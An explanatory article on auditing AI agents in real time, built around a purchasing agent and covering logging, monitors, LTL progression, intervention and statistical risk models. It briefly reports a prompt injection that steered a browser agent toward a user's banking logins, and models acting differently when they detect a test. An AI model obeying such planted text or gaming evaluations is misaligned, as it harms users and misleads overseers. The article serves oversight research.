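# Real-time auditing and behavioural models of AI agents: how outsiders can verify and influence what agents do

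## What it means to audit an agent while it acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on the world. It can send an email, edit a file or make a payment, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes text for a person to use. Most agents today are built around a large language model, and the surrounding software passes the model's requests to outside programs and returns the results. An audit of an agent is a systematic examination of its conduct against stated rules, sometimes by someone independent of the company that runs it. A real-time audit takes place while the agent is acting, early enough for somebody to stop a bad action.

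Agents differ from other software partly in degree. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, measure agency by how far a system acts directly in the world towards long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to achieve them. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the methods page for a survey of 30 products, uses more practical criteria. Among other things, a system must be able to make three or more tool calls on its own and to change outside systems as well as read them.

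Companies are adopting agents faster than they are learning to supervise them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. The agents are also doing more. The share of their tools that edit files, run code or move money rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

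### One run of a purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer puts an agent to work in its accounts department. The manufacturer is then the agent's deployer; the developer of the model inside it is a different company. One run might go like this:

1. An email arrives with an invoice for $12,400 from a supplier of steel fittings. The agent reads the attachment and picks out the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account.
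2. The agent makes a tool call, meaning a request to outside software, to the manufacturer's supplier database. The database returns a matching record and an open order for the same sum.
3. Because the amount is above $10,000, the agent writes to the finance manager and waits. The manager answers, "Fine, go ahead."
4. The agent calls the bank's payment interface. The bank returns a confirmation number, and the agent marks the invoice as paid.

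The trace is the ordered record of all this, including inputs, outputs, tool calls and approvals. The manufacturer has two rules: "no payment above $10,000 without human approval" and "every valid invoice is eventually paid". A specification is a rule precise enough for a program to check. Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events in time. A monitor is a program that reads the trace as it grows and reports whether each specification is violated, satisfied or still undecided.

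If the agent had skipped step 3, the payment would have broken the first rule immediately, and no later approval could have fixed that. An invoice that stays unpaid while the manager is thinking doesn't violate the second rule, because that rule sets no deadline. An agent could keep the first rule but break the second by never paying anyone, or do the reverse by paying every valid invoice on arrival. Checking either rule alone would therefore pass an agent that no company wants.

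Step 3 is also difficult because "Fine, go ahead" is ordinary English, while the monitor needs a yes-or-no fact about whether the payment was approved. The labelling function turns raw text and tool calls into such facts. This reply is easy to label, but it would be harder if the manager wrote, "Fine, but check the freight charge first."

### Logging, monitoring, auditing and intervention

People use these four words loosely, often for a single product. They name different activities, and a deployer can have one without the others.

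Logging means keeping a record of what an agent does. According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, developers usually attach small pieces of code to the software around the model, and these write an entry whenever the model or a tool does something. When several agents share a job, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends also recording the messages and handoffs between them, with identifiers that distinguish one copy of an agent from another. Even a careful log leaves things out. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a figure from the security company Sysdig that each action in an agent's own log corresponds to about seven processes visible at the core of the operating system. This is an early figure from a vendor that sells a product for monitoring that lower layer, but an investigator who has only the agent's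 log should expect a gap of this sort.

Monitoring means reading and judging events as they happen, which doesn't require storing them. Chan and colleagues distinguish a messaging service's filter, which can delete a harmful message at once, from its chat archive. Some cloud providers already offered certain customers terms without logging while still screening for abuse. Because a monitor judges events immediately, it can flag only what it can recognise at the time. It works well for enforcing spending limits, blocking forbidden tools and catching leaks of sensitive data, but not for detecting that a hiring agent is slowly filling a company with one kind of candidate, because the bias may show only in records of many decisions over a long period. Other problems can't be detected by watching a single agent. If several pricing agents collude, each one's trace may look normal, and a monitor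 would have to compare their price movements to detect the collusion.

Auditing is broader than either. An auditor of the purchasing agent might take a quarter's traces, compare each recorded approval with the finance manager's own mailbox, and look for split invoices. Two payments of $6,200 to one supplier on the same afternoon satisfy the $10,000 rule as written but defeat its purpose. A monitor for that rule would pass them both, but an auditor can object to the rule itself.

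Intervention means blocking, changing, delaying or replacing an action before it takes effect. The check therefore has to sit between the agent and the bank, because a monitor that reads the bank's confirmation is too late. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing large transactions until the deployer has verified the user's explicit approval, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud. Sysdig's product can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it. Stopping an agent altogether can be hard because it may have started other agents to do parts of its job, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for telling when one had. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products it surveyed, but none for four products that run autonomously.

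### Why a test before release cannot stand in for these

A careful deployer will test the purchasing agent before giving it access to the bank, perhaps on a thousand old invoices. The test shows only how that version of the agent handled those invoices. Chan and colleagues point out that deployers and users later train the model further, connect it to new tools and change how software calls it, and that two copies of one model can act differently because they have different tools and instructions. An agent can even change in the middle of a job, when it picks up a new skill or connection.

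The inputs change too, and strangers write many of them. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a "prompt injection", text that an attacker plants for an agent to read as an instruction. In their example, text hidden in a web page sent Perplexity's Comet browser agent to a user's banking site to extract login details. An invoice can contain such text just as easily. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, adds that agents are non-deterministic and behave differently when linked with other agents than when evaluated alone.

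OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that evaluations are proxies, because nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet. It also raises the worry that a model may notice a test and behave differently. In OpenAI's study, models prone to "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is looking for) respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production. The test was therefore useful for ranking models but unreliable for estimating how often a given model would misbehave.

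That is a good reason to keep testing, which can find a fault before any money moves. But auditors can't use a good score from January to record, assess or stop a payment the agent makes in March.

Confinement, which means giving the agent so few powers that its mistakes cannot matter, is a more serious alternative to monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that constraints work against failures somebody has predicted, and that monitoring is for the rest. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from a July 2026 security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and decided not to rely on isolated test environments alone (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The purchasing agent cannot be confined this tightly anyway, because the accounts department needs it to make payments.

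### Who stands outside, and what they want to know

External stakeholders are people and organisations outside the developer and deployer who have a claim to check or influence the agent. The purchasing agent has at least six.

The supplier is the affected person. It wants to know whether its invoice arrived, why the invoice hasn't been paid, and whether it is dealing with a machine. The bank provides the tool the agent calls, and wants to know whose agent is calling and whether the agent has authority to make this payment. A customer of the manufacturer, whose order details may pass through the agent, wants to know what the agent read and where it sent the information. An independent assessor wants to establish whether the controls the manufacturer describes operated, and needs traces that the manufacturer has not hand-picked.

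Regulators need to look across many agents and firms, because some harms don't appear in any one of them. Thousands of agents moving money at the same moment could overload a system that a single agent wouldn't disrupt. A court is the last to examine what happened, and it asks who controlled the decision, what evidence that person had, and when someone could still have stepped in.

Auditing an agent while it acts largely means answering three questions: which agent performed the action, whether it had authority to do so, and whether outsiders can verify the evidence independently. These questions come from a draft framework posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The draft is not itself a standard.

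Answering these questions exposes information about other people. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, since the records that make an agent accountable can also become a means of surveillance. They propose testing whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. Chan and colleagues would vary access by detail (totals, records without names, or records with names) and by quantity (everything, approved searches, or single records on request). Under that scheme, the supplier could see the entries for its own invoice, and a regulator might need only a count of unapproved payments until something looked wrong.

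Verifying an agent's conduct means establishing what it did and whether it kept the rules. An outsider who can do this may still be unable to influence the agent, which means changing what it does now or next time. The supplier might hold a complete trace proving that its invoice was valid and unpaid, and still have no way to get the money. The bank, by contrast, can refuse the payment even though it sees only the requests that reach it and knows nothing of the finance manager's reply.

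Jenkins and colleagues therefore argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act and a procedure to follow, not just a nominal place "in the loop". All of these are harder to provide when an agent acts faster than anyone can review. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that people harmed by agents may lack the power to intervene even with full knowledge of what the agents do. Legal duties can supply some of that power, and so can tool providers, by refusing agents that do not identify themselves. A refused agent might still bypass the official interface and use the website as a human would. Such refusals could also push users towards a few approved deployers, and Chan and colleagues count this concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals.

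### Where the ideas come from

Engineers were checking programs during execution long before language models. Watchdog timers, which restart a machine when its software stops responding, are an old hardware example. The name "runtime verification" dates from a workshop in 2001, and Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roșu did some of the early work at NASA's Ames Research Center, with spacecraft, rovers and aircraft electronics in mind. In this method, a tool builds a monitor from a formal specification. Engineers then add code to the program that sends its events to the monitor, which checks them against the specification as they arrive.

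In a textbook example from the programming language Java, a program that steps through a list should check whether another item exists before fetching it, and a monitor raises an alarm if the program fetches first. This is much like the $10,000 rule, which requires approval before payment. Runtime verification checks only the current run, whereas a full formal proof about a program covers every run the program could have. But runtime verification doesn't require a mathematical model of the whole system, which saves a lot of work when the system contains a language model. The purchasing agent's rule can be harder to check than the Java one, because a manager's email may be ambiguous in a way that a function call is not.

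In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed three measures for governing AI agents, without calling for their immediate adoption. Agent identifiers would show that a request or message came from an agent, and possibly which one. They could also link to an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, its test results and the parties responsible for it. A regulator with reports of a financial scam could then use the identifier on a transaction to find the agent's card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. Real-time monitoring would flag and perhaps filter bad behaviour as it occurred, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct events afterwards.

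Identifiers for agents are still patchy. Staufer and colleagues, working from public documents up to the end of 2025, found stable published identifying details for 7 of 30 agents and cryptographically signed web requests for one. In October 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, issued ten design principles that go beyond what current technology can fully deliver, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Real-time monitoring now has broad support, and OpenAI applies it to all internal deployments that use tools, but Srikumar and Nguyen found in July 2026 that no mature infrastructure existed for the volume of agents that companies were deploying. Activity logs are common but uneven. Ten of the 30 agents have detailed action traces, and the industry has no shared format. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models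 safer* reports that OpenAI now recommends tamper-proof storage for the transcripts of agents in training.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about auditing comes in several kinds that are easily confused. A mathematical proof can show that a monitor will catch every unapproved payment above $10,000, provided that every payment passes through the monitor and the labelling function recognises approvals correctly. Checking whether those conditions hold in a real accounts department requires observation. Statistical models of past runs provide weaker evidence. They estimate the probability that a run is heading for a violation, and the estimate is more reliable the more closely future runs resemble past ones.

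A working prototype shows that engineers can build a mechanism, and often how much delay it adds, usually on tasks they chose. To learn whether the mechanism prevents violations, researchers need a controlled experiment that runs comparable tasks with and without it. Even then, the result applies only to the agents, tasks and attacks tested.

Incident reports carry weight that laboratory results lack because they come from actual use. They can show that a failure happened, and sometimes who noticed it and how long that took, but they cannot give a failure rate because nobody counts the unnoticed failures or the successful runs. Reports by outside assessors are similarly limited to what the assessor found with the access the company allowed. Legal texts establish who may demand records or order a change, but only enforcement shows whether anyone does.

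Cost studies either measure how much a particular check added to the cost of running a particular system, or use economic models to calculate how much auditing would be worthwhile under assumptions about the harm it prevents. Neither kind can settle whether outside oversight slows innovation. That requires comparing what firms did under oversight with what they would have done without it, which can only be estimated.

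## Theory: what a monitor can decide from an unfinished run

A monitor has to judge a run before it ends. It can reach a final verdict on some rules but never on others, however long the run continues. Whether it can depends on the rule's logical form, so a deployer can work this out before starting the agent.

### The two purchasing rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run as a single sequence of steps. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977, and engineers now use it to specify hardware, software and business processes. They build each formula from propositions, statements that are true or false at each step. Three propositions are enough for a single invoice above $10,000: `received` (a valid invoice arrives at this step), `approved` (the finance manager's approval arrives at this step) and `paid` (the agent pays the invoice at this step).

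LTL keeps the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→), and adds four operators for time:

| Formula | Reading | True at a given step when |
|---|---|---|
| `X a` | next a | a is true at the following step |
| `F a` | eventually a | a is true now or at some later step |
| `G a` | always a | a is true now and at every later step |
| `a U b` | a until b | b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that |

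The payment rule, "every valid invoice is eventually paid", goes into this notation easily:

`G (received → F paid)`

The approval rule takes more care. The obvious attempt is `¬paid U approved`, no payment until approval. But U requires its right-hand side to come true at some point. If the manager turns the invoice down and the agent never pays it, everyone has behaved properly and the formula is still false. The rule therefore needs a second branch for invoices that nobody ever pays:

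`(¬paid U approved) ∨ G ¬paid`

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses almost the same two rules as examples. It also lets the labelling function draw on the whole history of a run, which allows a shorter approval rule. If that function supplies a proposition meaning "the manager has already approved this", the rule becomes `G (paid → already approved)`. The labelling function then keeps track of past approvals instead of the formula, and an outsider may find this harder to inspect, especially if a language model does the labelling.

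Neither formula identifies an invoice, so a deployer with 200 open invoices has to run 200 copies. Otherwise, one payment would count as paying them all.

### Three possible verdicts

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, and a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. In 2006 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart closed this gap with a three-valued semantics, which Alamdari and colleagues adopt. After a finite trace, the verdict on a rule is:

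- violated, if every possible continuation breaks the rule;
- satisfied, if every possible continuation keeps it;
- not yet decided, if some continuations keep it and others break it.

The standard is strict because people will act on the verdict. A verdict that holds for every continuation never needs correcting, so a bank can act on it at once. A monitor that judged each trace as if the run had just ended would report the payment rule as broken when an invoice came in, kept once the agent paid, and broken again when the next invoice arrived. A bank that suspended the agent at the first reported breach would do so as soon as an invoice arrived, before the agent could pay it.

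"Every possible continuation" includes many that the real agent could never produce. If the manufacturer has closed its only bank account, no payment will follow, but LTL alone still leaves the payment rule undecided. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes predictive methods that use a model of the system to reach a verdict from fewer observations. With such a model, a monitor could rule out the payment and return "violated" immediately. But that verdict depends on the model being accurate, and it could be wrong if someone reopens the account.

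### Rewriting a rule after each event

Checking infinitely many continuations one by one is out of the question. Progression gets round this by rewriting the formula. After each event, the monitor replaces the rule with whatever the rest of the run still has to meet. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza described the technique in 2000 for use in automated planning, and it needs only a few rewriting steps:

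- A proposition becomes True if it holds at this event, and False if it doesn't.
- `X a` becomes `a`.
- `G a` becomes (a, rewritten) ∧ `G a`.
- `F a` becomes (a, rewritten) ∨ `F a`.
- `a U b` becomes (b, rewritten) ∨ ((a, rewritten) ∧ `a U b`).
- For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites the parts and joins them up again.

It then simplifies the result in the usual way, so that "True ∧ a" becomes "a" and "False ∧ a" becomes "False". The verdict is "violated" if the whole formula reduces to False, "satisfied" if it reduces to True, and "not yet decided" otherwise.

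Take a bad run of the purchasing agent, in which it asks the finance manager for approval but pays before the answer comes.

| Event | True propositions | What remains of the approval rule | What remains of the payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The invoice arrives | `received` | the whole rule | `F paid`, and the whole rule |
| 2. The supplier database returns a match | none | the whole rule | `F paid`, and the whole rule |
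| 3. The agent writes to the manager | none | the whole rule | `F paid`, and the whole rule |
| 4. The agent pays | `paid` | False | the whole rule |
| 5. The manager answers, "Fine, go ahead" | `approved` | False | the whole rule |

The approval rule stays unchanged through the first three events, because the agent has neither paid nor received approval. At event 4 the agent pays, and the monitor rewrites both branches of the rule. In `¬paid U approved`, both `approved` and `¬paid` become False, which leaves "False ∨ (False ∧ ...)", or False. `G ¬paid` becomes "False ∧ ...", which is also False. The rule is therefore broken at event 4. The manager's approval at event 5 doesn't change the result, because rewriting False gives False.

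If the manager had answered before the payment, the until branch would have become True at that moment, and the monitor would have reported the approval rule as satisfied before any money moved.

For the payment rule, by contrast, the monitor adds an obligation, `F paid`, when the invoice arrives, and keeps the general rule for later invoices. The payment at event 4 fulfils that obligation, leaving only the general rule, as at the start of the run.

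### Rules that never get a final verdict

That return to the starting point would happen on any trace. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could still keep the payment rule by paying every outstanding and future invoice, or a new invoice could arrive and never be paid, which would break the rule. A monitor therefore cannot reach a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" from any finite trace.

In 2006 Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined a rule as monitorable if, at every point in every run, some continuation would still lead to a final verdict. The approval rule meets this condition, and the payment rule fails it from the first event on. If the payment rule is narrowed to "this invoice is eventually paid", a monitor can declare it satisfied when the money arrives, but can never declare it violated, however long the supplier waits.

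A monitor of the payment rule is still useful, because the remaining formula contains `F paid` for each unpaid invoice and so lists the debts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart later split "not yet decided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", which would distinguish a ledger with no unpaid invoices from one with some outstanding. An auditor can also declare the trace finished and judge it as a complete, finite sequence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines safe plans this way, since a plan has a last action. For a purchasing agent that runs all year, somebody has to choose the closing date, and an invoice that arrived the evening before will count as unpaid.

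The better repair is a deadline. Let `overdue` be a proposition that the labelling function takes from the clock and sets to true once 30 days have passed since the invoice arrived. The payment rule then becomes:

`G (received → (¬overdue U paid))`

If day 30 passes without payment, `¬overdue` and `paid` are both False at that step, and the formula simplifies to False. The supplier now has a definite breach with a date. The whole rule never reaches "satisfied", because more invoices may come, but the monitor can decide each invoice by day 30.

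A count of steps is a poor substitute for a date, because an agent may take 50 steps in a minute and then none over a weekend. The formula `paid ∨ X (paid ∨ X paid)`, for example, allows payment now or at either of the next two steps, which could be seconds or days away. A deadline set by date requires regular clock entries in the trace. An idle agent produces no events, so a monitor that runs only when the agent acts would not detect that the deadline had passed.

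### The soundness theorem and its condition

Alamdari and colleagues build progression into an algorithm, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). At each step, it collects the agent's latest input and output, uses the labelling function to determine which propositions are true, rewrites the formula and reports a verdict. TRAC treats the agent as a black box, so an outside assessor could run it without the model's weights or source code.

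Their theorem holds for any LTL rule and any finite history of inputs and outputs. If the labelling function is perfect, a verdict of "violated" means that no extension of the history can satisfy the rule, and a verdict of "satisfied" means that no extension can violate it. This follows from a basic property of progression, which is that a run satisfies a rule from one step onwards exactly when it satisfies the rewritten rule from the next step onwards. The equivalence applies at every event, so once the rule has been rewritten to False, no extension can satisfy the original rule.

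A "perfect" labelling function never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one. This is hard to achieve when the evidence is an email. Suppose the function mistakes the agent's own message at event 3, "Requesting approval for the attached invoice", for the approval itself. The approval rule becomes True, and the unapproved payment at event 4 passes. If the function instead misses a real approval, the monitor reports a proper payment as a breach. Both errors are permanent, because a verdict of True or False cannot change.

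Partly for this reason, Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that restarts from the original rule after each final verdict. It tolerates noisy labels better and can count repeated breaches. However, restarting can cause false alarms with "until" rules. If `approved` is true only at the moment the approval arrives, the monitor reports "satisfied", restores the original rule and then flags the legitimate payment that follows. The shorter form, `G (paid → already approved)`, avoids this.

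The theorem also guarantees only that every final verdict is right. The algorithm may fail to give a verdict that the three-valued semantics would justify. For example, if an invoice is outstanding, the remainder contains `F paid`. If the legal department then bans all payments to the supplier, that adds `G ¬paid`. Nobody can obey both, so the correct verdict is "violated". But progression leaves the pair unchanged after every event without a payment, so the verdict stays at "not yet decided". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the gap and cite Bauer and Yliès Falcone's view that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. Contradictory orders from two departments don't seem so far-fetched, but a deployer can test a set of rules for contradictions before loading it, though this takes some computing time.

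### Progression compared with automata

Most runtime monitors use an automaton instead. Before the run, an engineer compiles the rule into a set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of propositions. The approval rule needs three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. When an event arrives, the monitor only looks up one entry in the table. The standard construction for three-valued verdicts also checks whether the rule can still be satisfied or violated from each state, so it catches contradictions like the one above.

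When a formula is compiled into an automaton, the number of states can, in the worst case, grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length, and any change to the rules means compiling again. Progression needs no compilation, so a deployer can add or remove a rule while the agent is working. On some traces, however, the remaining formula can grow long, which makes each step slower.

For outsiders, being able to read the remaining formula may matter more than speed. A supplier can understand `F paid` as meaning that the invoice is still unpaid, but would learn little from hearing that an automaton is in state 17. TRAC also keeps a witness, adding an entry whenever an event changes the formula. For the approval rule in the bad run, the witness has a single entry, which records event 4 with its input, its output, the label `paid` and the result False. A regulator could check that by hand.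 An assessor with the full trace can also rerun the monitor on each prefix and should get the same verdict at every step, as long as the labelling function gives the same labels.

### Stopping a run, changing an action, inserting one

To prevent the payment at event 4, the monitor has to label and test the agent's *request* to pay before the bank receives it. The rules the monitor can then enforce depend on the actions it can take.

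Fred Schneider analysed the simplest case in 2000. His security automata follow a program step by step and halt it just before an action that would break the rule. Schneider showed that this method can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that can only be broken at a definite point in a run. The approval rule is a safety property. If the agent requests the payment at event 4 without approval, the monitor halts the run before any money moves.

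A monitor cannot enforce the payment rule by halting the agent, and halting makes a breach certain if no one else pays the invoices. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because a breach now happens on a definite day, so a monitor can check it. The monitor still cannot enforce the rule by halting, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped on day 29.

In 2005 Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors, which they called edit automata. These can suppress an action, insert a new one, or hold actions back and release them later. For the approval rule, such a monitor could hold the payment request until the manager approves it, while the agent continues with the rest of the day's invoices. For the payment rule with a deadline, it could insert the missing payment on day 29.

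A monitor that can insert payments needs access to the bank account, so somebody then has to audit the monitor. It can insert a request for approval but should not insert the approval, because approving the action itself would defeat the purpose of the rule. Holding actions back also has limits, because an agent often needs the result of one tool call to choose the next, and the monitor has to return something while it holds a call.

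A monitor has further options with language-model agents, because their actions begin as text that software can request again. Alamdari and colleagues define an intervening monitor as one that may change the agent's next input or its proposed output. It can sample several outputs and pick the one least likely to lead to a breach, add a reminder of the rule at risk to the prompt, or take the next action from a more cautious model. These methods reduced violations in their experiments. The definition gives a much weaker guarantee than Schneider's halting, since it requires only that the change not make the desired behaviour less probable.

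Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that combines substitution with a hard constraint. It translates the rules into first-order logic and runs a solver while the model generates a tool call, so that the model produces a compliant call instead of a forbidden one. This works for rules about the order of actions, where a permitted alternative exists. If the only useful next step is a payment that nobody has approved, the agent still has to wait.

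### Where the specifications come from

All of this assumes that somebody has written the right formula. Few people know both LTL and how the company's accounts department works. An obvious shortcut is to have a language model translate the company's policy into LTL, though that leaves open whose rules go into the policy.

Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies of specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, consider this translation the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence comes from the *Planetarium* benchmark (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), on which models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists objects, a starting situation and a goal, so it differs from a rule for a monitor, but the task of turning English into exact symbols is similar.

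The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of an English description and a correct PDDL version, all from three toy settings: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Many different PDDL files can describe the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues don't compare the texts word for word. They convert the model's answer and the reference into graphs of objects and facts, add whatever the goal implies, and check whether renaming the objects turns one graph into the other. Without examples, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its answers described a problem that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% is the score of the best model the researchers trained specially for the task.

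Many of the failures arose because models declared object types that the supplied setting didn't have, not because of misunderstandings. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this error.

Newer models have scored higher. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) retested about 60 of the benchmark's problems in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. Without examples, GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right at the first attempt and Claude Opus 4.7 got 96.7%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 18.3%. The two strong models matched the reference in only 7% to 25% of cases on harder problems involving time and quantities, as a 30-day deadline and a $10,000 threshold do. That test required an exact match apart from names, so some of the misses may have been acceptable translations.

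Translating English into temporal logic remains harder than translating the toy planning problems. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 LTL formulas, described each in four English versions, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 62.8%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex. Some had up to 80 operators and propositions, against eight in the approval rule, so accuracy on ordinary company policies is probably higher than the overall average. But when they replaced the abstract placeholders with instructions to a robot moving between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 fell to 48.4%. Company policies, like the robot instructions, require the translator to connect everyday words to propositions.

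Real requirements written in English may also have more than one correct translation. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents and had six models translate each one five times. They judged all 450 answers by hand, using formulas they had written beforehand only as guides, because loose wording often allows several sound readings. They conclude that current models are becoming useful assistants for a process that people still supervise.

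Even a small translation error can ruin a rule. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly, and one of its incorrect translations required a system to set an output at the same instant it entered a mode. The same error in the payment rule would give `G (received → paid)`, which requires the agent to pay each invoice in the same step it arrives. The accounts department would notice this within an hour, because almost every invoice would raise an alarm.

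A mistake that makes the rule too lenient is more dangerous. Suppose a model translates "no payment above $10,000 without human approval" as `G (paid → F approved)`, which requires only that each payment be approved at some point. On the bad run above, the agent pays at event 4, the approval arrives at event 5, and the monitor reports no violation. The soundness theorem still holds, but not for the intended rule. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, where a correct checker gives a clean verdict on unsafe conduct. It may be worse than having no monitor, since people who trust the verdict will stop looking for violations.

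Human authors also write rules that are too lenient by mistake, and the approval rule in this section is an example. After a single approval the formula becomes True permanently, so the agent could pay the same invoice twice without the monitor reporting a violation. Adding the rule `G (paid → X G ¬paid)` fixes this by forbidding any payment after the first.

Several methods help people catch such errors, though none proves that a translation is right. Newcomb and Ochoa ask the model to explain which phrase of the requirement became which part of the formula. This helps non-experts, but the explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake. A second model may also miss it. When Rosa and colleagues checked 24 outputs by hand, their reviewing model's verdict matched the human judgement in only 13. Bayat and colleagues use fixed grammatical templates to turn the formula back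 into English, and ask the user to confirm the English before anything runs. The finance manager would then read something like "always, if the invoice is paid, then eventually it is approved", and might spot the problem.

A deployer can also test each new formula on a few short traces whose correct verdict everyone agrees on. For example, the five events in the table violate the approval rule, so any version of the rule that lets them pass is wrong.

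## Statistical models: predicting a violation from past behaviour

For most of a run, an exact monitor can only return "not yet decided", but some undecided runs are more likely than others to end in a violation. An agent that has just drafted an email full of customer data may do nothing wrong, but a supervisor with time to check only one agent would choose it over one that is looking up an exchange rate. Statistical models use records of what the agent did in earlier runs to estimate how likely a violation is.

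### Building a model from traces

Suppose the purchasing agent also answers questions about customers' orders, and the manufacturer forbids it to send a customer's data to the wrong party. An engineer first makes a short list of the situations that matter for this rule, called abstract states. Four are enough here: customer data read, email drafted, data sent to the wrong party, and finished safely.

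The engineer then labels the stored traces with these states and counts the moves between them. Say the agent read customer data 1,000 times, drafted an email in 300 of those cases and finished safely in the other 700. Of the 300 drafts, it sent 30 to the wrong party. The probability of moving from "data read" to "drafted" is then 300/1,000, or 0.3, and the probability of moving from "drafted" to "wrong party" is 30/300, or 0.1.

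The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and, for each state, probabilities for the next state that add up to 1. "Discrete-time" means that time is counted in steps, not seconds. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the agent got there.

We can calculate the chance of reaching the forbidden state by working backwards from the final states. It is 1 at "wrong party" and 0 at "finished safely". At the draft it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0, or 10%, and at "data read" it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0, or 3%. With a 5% threshold, the monitor raises no alarm when the agent reads the data but raises one at the draft, before the agent sends the email.

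Real agents return to earlier steps. If the agent goes back to read more data after half of its drafts, the risk at "data read" (*r*) and the risk at the draft (*d*) depend on each other: *r* = 0.3*d* and *d* = 0.1 + 0.5*r*. Solving these equations gives *d* = 11.8% and *r* = 3.5%. Programs called probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, do this for much larger chains.

Engineers write queries for a model checker in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. PCTL attaches probabilities to operators like F and G. The query `P=? [F leaked]` returns the probability that the data eventually leaks. The rule `P≤0.05 [F leaked]`, which requires that probability to be at most 5%, is true at "data read" and false at the draft.

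A Markov decision process (MDP) separates the agent's choices from chance. For example, an agent with an open draft might send it immediately, with a 10% risk of a violation, or look up the recipient first, with a 1% risk. A Markov chain averages the two risks, weighted by how often the agent chose each action in the past. An MDP lists each action with its own probabilities and leaves the choice open, so the model checker computes the highest and lowest risk the agent's choices could produce. An auditor who doesn't trust the agent to keep behaving as it has should use the highest value.

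Most alarms at a 10% risk are false. In the example, the monitor would hold all 300 drafts, and 270 of them would have gone to the right party. This many false alarms is acceptable if each one leads only to a quick check of the address, but not if each one shuts down the accounts department.

### How many observations it takes

The estimate of 0.1 rests on 300 drafts, and another 300 would give a slightly different figure. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* is the share in *n* independent observations, then:

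P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Estimating *p* to within one percentage point at 95% confidence means setting ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05. This gives *n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400.

That figure counts drafts, and only three in ten data reads lead to one, so the manufacturer would need to record roughly 61,500 data reads. Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible value of *p*, so it overestimates the number of drafts needed when *p* is small. A sharper bound that uses the observed share requires about 7,000 drafts when that share is 10%. The 300 drafts in the example put the true risk at roughly 7% to 14%, which supports an alarm threshold of 5% but not one of 9%.

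Rare violations are harder to predict. An agent that misdirects 10% of its drafts has about a 4% chance of getting 30 in a row right, and simple counting would then put the risk at zero. To avoid this, engineers often use Laplace smoothing, which adds a small imaginary count, usually one, to every transition they consider possible. After 30 clean drafts the estimate becomes 1/32, or about 3%, but it is above zero only because of the imaginary count.

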